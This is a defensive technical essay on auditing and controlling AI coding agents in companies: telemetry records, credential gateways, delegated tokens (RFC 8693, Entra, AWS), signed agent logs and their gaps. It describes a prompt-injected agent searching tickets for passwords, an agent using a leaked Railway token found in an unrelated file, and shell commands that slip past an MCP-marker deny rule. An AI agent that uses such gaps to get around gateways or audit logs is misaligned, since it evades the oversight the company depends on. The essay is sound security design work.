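If a company excludes prompts and replies, its records can still contain credentials. Almost half of the matching records were tool arguments, which include shell commands, and Elastic's script saves every command. Hooks have an advantage over EDR because they normally receive the command as the model wrote it. If the agent refers to `$DEPLOY_TOKEN`, the hook's record contains that name and not the token. If the model writes out the actual token, both the hook and EDR records will contain it.

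The study also shows that a record of requests is not enough to establish what an agent changed. Of 3,548 edits the agent requested, 40 (1.1%) never succeeded. An investigator who looked only at requests would think the agent had made those edits.

One study found that time is a poor guide to which sessions are related. In 24 pairs of sessions, one session read a file that the other had written. A rule that linked each session to any that started within ten minutes of its end found only six of these pairs, because the typical gap between writing and reading was 8.8 days. If an agent leaves a harmful script in a project, another session may use it more than a week later, so investigators should trace which sessions read the file.

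All these results come from one developer using one agent. The paper presents them as a pilot, and the rates at another company could be very different. Files were also matched by path instead of content, so some of the 24 pairs may be wrong.

### Full content or metadata only

Security teams disagree about how much of a session to collect. Those who favor collecting the full content argue that prompts and tool results often show why an agent ran its commands, which is not clear from the commands alone.

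Elastic chose to record only metadata from Cursor, meaning commands, file paths and tool names but not file contents, prompts or replies. It argues that incident responders mostly need to know what happened, and that this data is no more intrusive than ordinary records of which programs run. Before the rollout, it published a page telling staff what it would collect and who could read the data. Elastic reports no objections to the idea, although that is the employer's account.

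Metadata still reveals a lot about a person's work. Command records show when an engineer starts work, how often their commands fail and which projects they work on. Claude Code's metrics include lines of code and the time the engineer spends typing or reading, and Anthropic suggests using them to measure productivity. A manager could use the same figures to rank staff. A company that wants only security records can export the events without the metrics, as one of Anthropic's examples does.

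It can also be hard to keep content out of these records. Elastic's script copies Cursor's original message into a field called `raw` in each record, so that it captures new fields as soon as Cursor adds them. If a new field contained part of a file, the script would save that too, unless it removed the field. A company with a metadata-only policy should list the fields it keeps and drop everything else.

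It is probably better to send metadata to the SIEM and keep full sessions in a separate store that only a few investigators can open. Most searches do not need the content, and a large company's SIEM may have hundreds of users. Elastic limits access even to its metadata, because the metadata shows in detail how individual engineers work. A company that can already retrieve transcripts from the vendor may not need a second copy.

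The company should remove credentials from any data it keeps before saving it. The data saved by the Intel prototype contained no text that looked like a credential, mainly because the prototype left out prompts, commands and tool output. It could show that an agent had run something at 2 p.m., but not that the command was `aws ecs describe-services`. A security team that needs commands has to rely on filters like Cursor's, which miss some secrets, so the company has to protect the collector as carefully as the systems those secrets give access to.

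## Gateways and separate identities for agents

Telemetry and session records don't remove credentials from the engineer's laptop, so an agent that opens `.env` still finds a working token. A company can keep such tokens off the laptop with a gateway, a service between agents and other systems. The gateway holds the real credentials and checks, forwards and records each call. The company can also give the agent its own identity, so that the systems it calls can log the agent's name next to the engineer's.

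### One call through a gateway

Suppose the company puts a gateway in front of the ticket system. When the agent in the failed-deployment example searches for tickets, the call now goes as follows:

1. The client sends the search to the gateway, with a short-lived token that identifies the engineer and the agent.
2. The gateway checks that the company issued the token and that it has not expired.
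3. The gateway asks a policy service whether this agent may search tickets for this engineer.
4. If the policy allows it, the gateway takes the ticket system's API key from an encrypted store and adds it to the request.
5. The gateway forwards the request and returns the results to the client, without the key.
6. The gateway records the time, the engineer, the agent, the search and the decision.

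South recommends keeping the policy service separate from the program that enforces its decisions, so that a security team can change a rule in one place instead of in every application. South also points out that a gateway can translate for older systems. The ticket system in the example has no built-in support for agents and receives the same API key as before.

The agent can no longer leak that key, because the key is not on the laptop. But the ticket system still logs the team's shared account, so the analyst has to find the engineer's name in the gateway's log and match the two entries. Teleport, which sells access-control software, describes the same problem on AWS. If every user's calls run under one AWS role, CloudTrail records the role and not the person behind the call. Everyone's agents also get the same permissions, so a role with enough access for the most senior engineer gives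 that access to the newest one too.

JFrog's *Propagating User Identity From AI Agents to Your Tools* describes ways for Amazon's AgentCore gateway to pass on the engineer's identity. The gateway can add the engineer's name to the request as a header, but JFrog recommends this only for giving context to a system the company controls, not for signing in. Alternatively, the engineer can complete a second, one-time login to the ticket system, and a central vault keeps the resulting token for later calls. The ticket system would then log the engineer by name, but it still would not record the agent.

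### Why refused calls matter

Suppose a bug report contains hidden instructions for the agent to search another team's tickets for passwords. The gateway blocks the request before it reaches the ticket system, so a security team that checked only the ticket system's log would find no record of the attempt.

Refused calls can be recorded outside the gateway, so Docker (2026), which sells a policy and audit product for agents, overstates its case when it argues that refused calls and calls held for a person's approval are visible only at the point of enforcement. The model requests a call and the client sends the refusal back to it, so a session transcript would normally contain both. Services also log some refusals, and CloudTrail normally records requests that AWS denies for lack of permission. But a company may not have the transcript, and the gateway's record also shows which rule blocked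 the call.

A burst of refused requests from one laptop may be the earliest sign that hostile text has redirected an agent, and it comes before the company has lost anything. Refusals also show which rules obstruct ordinary work. If a rule stops agents from reading build logs forty times a day, the security team should fix it before engineers find a way around it.

Docker can send its records straight to a SIEM and keeps a searchable copy for 90 days. So far, the records cover only agents in Docker's own sandboxes, but Docker plans to add decisions from its MCP gateway. The records leave out prompts, agent output and the values in each request, so an analyst could see that a policy had refused a call but not exactly what the agent had asked for.

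### Calls that go around the gateway

A gateway records only the calls that pass through it. If the ticket system's key is still in the MCP configuration file, the agent can read the key and query the ticket system directly. At PocketOS, the agent found a Railway token in an unrelated file. A gateway would have made no difference as long as the token was in that file and Railway accepted it from anywhere.

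AWS's way of marking agent traffic has the same weakness. When a call passes through one of the MCP servers that AWS operates, AWS adds a marker that a company's permission rules can check for. An AWS workshop has users ask their agent for a rule that allows deletions in S3 only when the request did not come through the MCP server. But an agent with a shell can run `aws s3 rm` under the engineer's login session. That request has no marker, so the rule allows the deletion as if the engineer had typed the command. AWS also records less about the agent than it would if the request had gone through the MCP server.

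A company could close this gap by giving the everyday login session on laptops read-only access and requiring a separate sign-in for deletions. It should also remove old keys from configuration files once the gateway has them, and replace any that agents may already have read. The company's own services can reject requests from any address except the gateway's. This restriction is practical for the internal deployment API but much harder for GitHub, because engineers push code from their laptops all day.

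A gateway would not record the agent reading `.env` either, but if the gateway holds the tokens, the file contains much less that is worth stealing.

### Impersonation and delegation

When an agent uses the engineer's AWS session, AWS cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the engineer's. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard for exchanging one access token for another, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the agent receives some or all of the engineer's rights, and the service can identify only the engineer. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service can identify it as acting for the engineer.

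A company can make impersonation fairly safe by issuing a token that expires after a minute or works only once, which limits what a thief could do with it. But the service's log would still contain only the engineer's name.

The standard works well for the internal deployment API, which the agent originally reached with a test application's token. With a gateway in front of that API, the exchange has four stages:

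1. The engineer signs in to the company's login service, which issues a token that identifies the engineer.
2. When the agent calls the API, the gateway sends the login service two tokens. The `subject_token` identifies the engineer and the `actor_token` identifies the agent. The gateway also specifies the API and the right it needs.
3. The login service checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this engineer. The engineer's token can include a `may_act` field that names the permitted agent.
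4. The login service issues a new token for the API, and the gateway attaches it to the agent's request.

The new token might contain the following:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://deploy.example.com",
  "sub": "maria@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent-0417" },
  "scope": "deployments.read",
  "exp": 1791381900
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the engineer, and `act` identifies the agent. The other fields give the login service that issued the token (`iss`), the API that may accept it (`aud`), the permitted action (`scope`) and the expiry time (`exp`), which here is 14:05 UTC on 7 October 2026, written as seconds since 1970.

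A company can use token exchange and still end up with impersonation. The `actor_token` is optional, and Jones and colleagues say that delegation is impossible if the request contains only a `subject_token`. Even if the request contains both tokens, the login service determines whether the new token will name both parties. A company therefore can't tell what the logs will show from a vendor's statement that it supports RFC 8693, and should ask to see a sample token.

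The exchange also leaves the engineer's original token valid. If that token is on the laptop and the API accepts it, the agent can skip the exchange and appear as the engineer. The company can prevent this by making the original token valid only at the login service. The login service should also require the gateway to identify itself, because otherwise anyone who stole the engineer's token could exchange it for others. Cancelling the original token does not automatically cancel the new ones, which is a good reason to let them expire within minutes.

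### The deployment call with both names

The table compares the API's log entry for the original call with the entry it could write for a call with the new token.

| Field | Original entry | Entry with the delegated token |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:31 | 14:02:31 |
| Engineer | Missing | `maria@example.com` |
| Caller | `test-application` | `coding-agent-0417` |
| Permission | Everything the test application may do | `deployments.read` |
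| Request | Read the latest deployment | Read the latest deployment |
| Agent session | Missing | A trace ID, if the client and gateway pass one on |

Before, the analyst had to use VPN records to trace the request to a laptop and EDR records to find the program that sent it. The new entry has both names. It does not show whether Maria asked for the check or hostile text prompted it, so the analyst still needs the trace ID to find the session. It also does not prove that the model requested the call, since another program on the laptop may be able to use the agent's identity.

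The company's engineers have to change the API before any of this works. The API must verify the login service's signature and reject tokens that have expired or are meant for another system. It must limit the agent to `deployments.read`, even though Maria may be able to start and delete deployments. It must also log both `sub` and `act`. An API that ignored `act` would accept the token and log only Maria. Because nothing would fail, the company might not notice until an investigation.

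A company can rewrite its own API but not the ticket system or GitHub. South says that existing login standards work well for agents inside one organisation but less well for agents that work across several.

### What AWS, Microsoft and GitHub support

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) announces a service similar to the one in the example. The service issues a token that carries both the user's and the agent's identity and works only for the system the agent is calling. The user does not have to approve each system separately. AWS built this for agents that developers create with its AgentCore tools, so a company's use of AWS does not by itself give Claude Code in an engineer's terminal such a token.

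AWS has a different system for coding agents on laptops. Engineers can connect clients such as Claude, Cursor and Visual Studio Code to the AWS MCP Server by signing in through a browser. According to AWS, the agent gets no permissions beyond the engineer's own. If the agent in the example checked the failed service this way, CloudTrail would record the engineer's identity, a marker that the call came through the MCP server, and a sign-in session that an analyst can trace to the engineer's approval.

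That is enough to separate the agent's calls from commands the engineer typed, but it may not identify the agent. In AWS's sample log entry, the client's ID ends in a long random string, and the sign-in returns to an address on the user's machine. Neither contains a product name. To know which client made a call, a company may have to keep its own list of these IDs.

The MCP server's own log entries contain far more than CloudTrail records for an ordinary `aws` command. AWS's sample entry includes an exact copy of the request, the text of the reply and an MCP session ID. The documentation says recent events appear in CloudTrail's Event history, but the sample is a data event, a type that Event history never shows. A company should make a test call to see where the entries appear. It should also restrict access to these logs, because a reply can contain secrets.

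If an agent misbehaves, an administrator can cancel its refresh token, which stops it from getting new access tokens, but existing ones keep working for up to an hour. To cut the agent off sooner, AWS recommends a rule that denies every request from that sign-in session. Unlike disabling the whole account, this would presumably let the engineer keep working in another session.

Microsoft gives agents identities in Entra, its directory service. When an agent acts for a person, Microsoft puts the person's ID in a field called `oid` and the agent's in `azp` or `appid`. The number 11 in the `xms_act_fct` field marks the caller as an agent. That field can hold several numbers in any order, so a service that checks whether the whole field equals 11 will miss some agents.

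An Entra agent can also have its own user account. Its tokens then give the account type as "user", and the `oid` field contains the ID of the agent's account instead of a person's. A service that reads only those two fields would log the agent as an employee.

Entra's agent identities do not suit a terminal tool on a laptop very well. Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026) says that agents must be "confidential clients", meaning programs that can keep a secret of their own. A tool running under the engineer's account cannot reliably hide a secret from other programs under the same account, so a company would probably need a gateway or another server to hold the agent's identity.

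GitHub already records both parties for Copilot's cloud agent, but not for an agent that runs `gh` on a laptop.

| System | Where the engineer appears | Where the agent appears | Use with a coding agent on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore | In the new token | In the same token | Only if the company connects the agent to AgentCore |
| AWS MCP Server | AWS identity in CloudTrail | An MCP marker and a client ID | Yes, for calls through the server |
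| Microsoft Entra | `oid` | `azp` or `appid` | Probably only through a gateway or server |
| GitHub | `user` in the audit log | `actor_is_agent` and a session ID | No, only Copilot's cloud agent |

A company that uses several of these systems needs a different search for each. *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the internet standards body, says existing standards define no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user. Auth0, which sells login software, has adopted the draft. In Auth0's tokens, the agent appears in `act` when it works for a user and in `sub` when it works on its own behalf. A SIEM rule that treats every `sub` as a person would therefore sometimes be wrong, and a rule that looks for `act` would miss Microsoft's agents.

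The draft expires on 1 November 2026 unless someone renews it. The US standards agency, NIST, has also begun a project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. Ganesan cites a concept paper and a summary of comments from the project, which suggests that NIST will not finish its guidance soon.

### The Agent Authenticator

A delegated token can still be stolen. Most access tokens work for whoever holds them, so malware that copies one can use it from another machine until it expires. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator is a design for preventing this. It borrows from passkeys, which sign a person in to a website with a private key that normally stays in secure hardware. A passkey requires a fingerprint, a PIN or some other action each time, so an agent cannot use one unattended.

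In the design, a separate background program called the authenticator holds a different key for each agent and service. The model never receives the keys. The call to the deployment API would work as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, the engineer uses a passkey to sign a mandate. It lists the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry time.
2. The agent asks to read the latest deployment. The client takes the API's address from the live connection, so hostile text cannot trick the model into logging in to an attacker's site with the API's key.
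3. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate. If the action needs approval, the engineer's phone displays that exact action, and the approval covers it only once.
4. The authenticator signs the request with the key for that API.
5. The API checks the signature, the mandate and a counter that must rise each time. It then issues a short-lived token that works only together with the agent's key.

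The authenticator also writes a signed record of each request it approves or refuses. Each record depends on the one before, as in the Intel prototype, but the agent cannot rewrite the log because it lacks the signing key. The services also receive the latest hash with each login, so they hold independent evidence of what the log contained. An administrator could still stop the authenticator, so Ganesan proposes a regular signed signal whose absence would reveal the interruption.

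Ganesan has not built a full version of the design and reports no measurements of speed, cost or ease of use. Ganesan instead judges how five incidents would have turned out under the design, and concludes that it would have blocked three and contained two. Ganesan counts the Nx theft among the three because the laptops would have had no credentials to steal. But the Nx malware took the engineers' own GitHub and npm tokens, which would still have been on the laptops unless the companies had replaced the engineers' credentials as well as the agents'.

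The design also has trouble telling programs apart on a laptop. The authenticator signs only for programs it launched and any programs those start. If an agent runs `npm install` and a package contains malware, the malware is one of those programs and could probably request anything that the mandate allows without fresh approval. Ganesan treats everything the agent starts as untrusted, so the mandate has to be narrow enough to limit the damage, but an engineer in a hurry may not write a narrow one.

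### Signed records of an agent's work

The authenticator's records each describe a single call. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a signed record for a whole piece of work, such as the agent sessions behind one commit. Both authors work at JFrog, which sells software for storing and releasing packages and would benefit if companies needed somewhere to keep such records.

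In the proposal, hooks or a proxy capture each session and upload the log to a registry, which a strong implementation would keep out of the agent's reach. When someone commits the code, a program writes and signs a statement that identifies the commit, the sessions that edited it, the client and an accountable owner. The statement also includes a hash of each session log. Before the company merges or deploys the change, a gate checks the statement and blocks the change if the statement is missing or its signature fails verification.

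Some coding agents already export commit SHAs, which let an analyst find the session behind a commit. The JFrog proposal adds a common format for different vendors' agents. More importantly, it adds the gate, so an engineer who switched off the hooks could not release the code without someone noticing.

A signature proves only that a particular signer produced the record and that nobody has changed it since. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that it does not make the record complete or true. If a hook missed a command, the company would have a valid signature on an incomplete log. The list of tools and the names of human reviewers are optional fields, so a record can be valid without showing that anyone reviewed the code.

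The proposal is also much better suited to code changes than to other actions. The agent that investigated the failed deployment committed nothing, so a system that wrote records only for commits would have no record of its work. Kainan and Hershman allow for other kinds of work, such as a support case with a ticket number, but the company would have to define each kind and decide when a piece of that work ends. They describe the components but report no results from using them.

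### Objections and replies

Setting up separate identities takes time. Before an Entra agent can act for a signed-in user, Microsoft requires a template for the agent, an identity based on it, and a registered application that signs the user in. Microsoft's notes on these templates list obstacles, each of which "has cost real engineering hours". A company can reduce the work by starting with the few systems where a mistake would do the most damage, such as production databases. AWS's managed MCP servers add their markers without any configuration, but the markers carry much less information than a delegated token.

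A more serious worry is that engineers will bypass the controls because they are interrupted too often. Command-line tools are designed to use saved logins, and an agent working overnight may stop until someone approves a request. South warns that people who face thousands of requests will approve them by reflex.

Some of this is avoidable. Git can already request a token from a helper program each time it needs one. Ganesan's design uses that feature, so the engineer and the agent would still run `git push` as before. South recommends a login standard called CIBA, which sends a request to the user's phone while the agent carries on with other work. Neither approach stops people from approving requests by reflex. Ganesan would require approval only for actions the mandate lists, but concedes that researchers still need to test whether people read the prompts.

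#### Long chains of agents

Agents increasingly pass work to other agents, and each handover makes it harder to know whose authority a call relies on. Tokens that follow RFC 8693 can record the chain of agents in nested `act` fields. The outermost field identifies the agent making the call, and the inner ones identify the agents before it.

However, the standard tells services to ignore earlier agents when deciding whether to allow a call. If an agent that had read a hostile web page passed a task to a more trusted agent, a service following the standard could not refuse the trusted agent's call for that reason. An analyst could see the chain only afterwards. The standard also does not require each agent to receive fewer rights than the one before, whereas Ganesan's design lets an agent pass on only part of its own mandate.

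Oleria's *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed* describes a system that Uber published in May 2026, in which an on-call agent calls an investigation agent, which calls an MCP gateway. At each handover, a token exchange narrows the rights and records who is acting for whom. Oleria sells identity software and is describing another company's system, so its account is better evidence that the design is feasible than that it works well.

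*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that could reliably trace an agent's important actions to a person, keep them within what that person had delegated, and let the person contest them afterwards. The review excluded vendors' marketing, which makes its findings more trustworthy but means it may have missed some working products.

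Surapani and colleagues also identify the unsolved problem of limiting the combined effect of many calls, which better tokens would not fix. A policy may let an agent read one customer record, and a gateway may correctly approve 500 such reads. The log would name the right engineer and agent for every read, but the agent would still have copied the customer list. A gateway can cap the number of calls, but it is hard to choose a cap that prevents this without blocking ordinary work.

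#### One place with all the keys

A gateway that holds credentials for many systems is an attractive target because someone who broke into it could reach all of them. An outage at the gateway could also stop every agent in the company. A gateway can have more access than the engineer it serves. If it checks only that a request came from an approved agent, an engineer could use the agent to read data they are not allowed to see.

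The usual reply is that the keys are already at risk on hundreds of laptops, and a company can guard one server better. This is persuasive if the gateway exchanges tokens, because it then needs few permanent keys and an attacker would get mostly tokens that soon expire. It is less persuasive for the ticket system, whose permanent key the gateway must store. In either case, the gateway should check the engineer's own permissions on every call.

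#### Agents outside the system

None of these measures covers an agent on an engineer's own computer that uses the engineer's ordinary login. The gateway never receives the call, and the service accepts the session as valid. South adds that agents that control a web browser bypass the usual controls on APIs, because they click the same buttons as a person.

The company can refuse logins from devices it does not manage, which removes many of these cases but also stops engineers from working on their own machines. For the most dangerous actions, it can require a fresh confirmation on the engineer's phone, whether the engineer or an agent sent the request. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions similarly protects the data without Railway having to know that an agent was involved.
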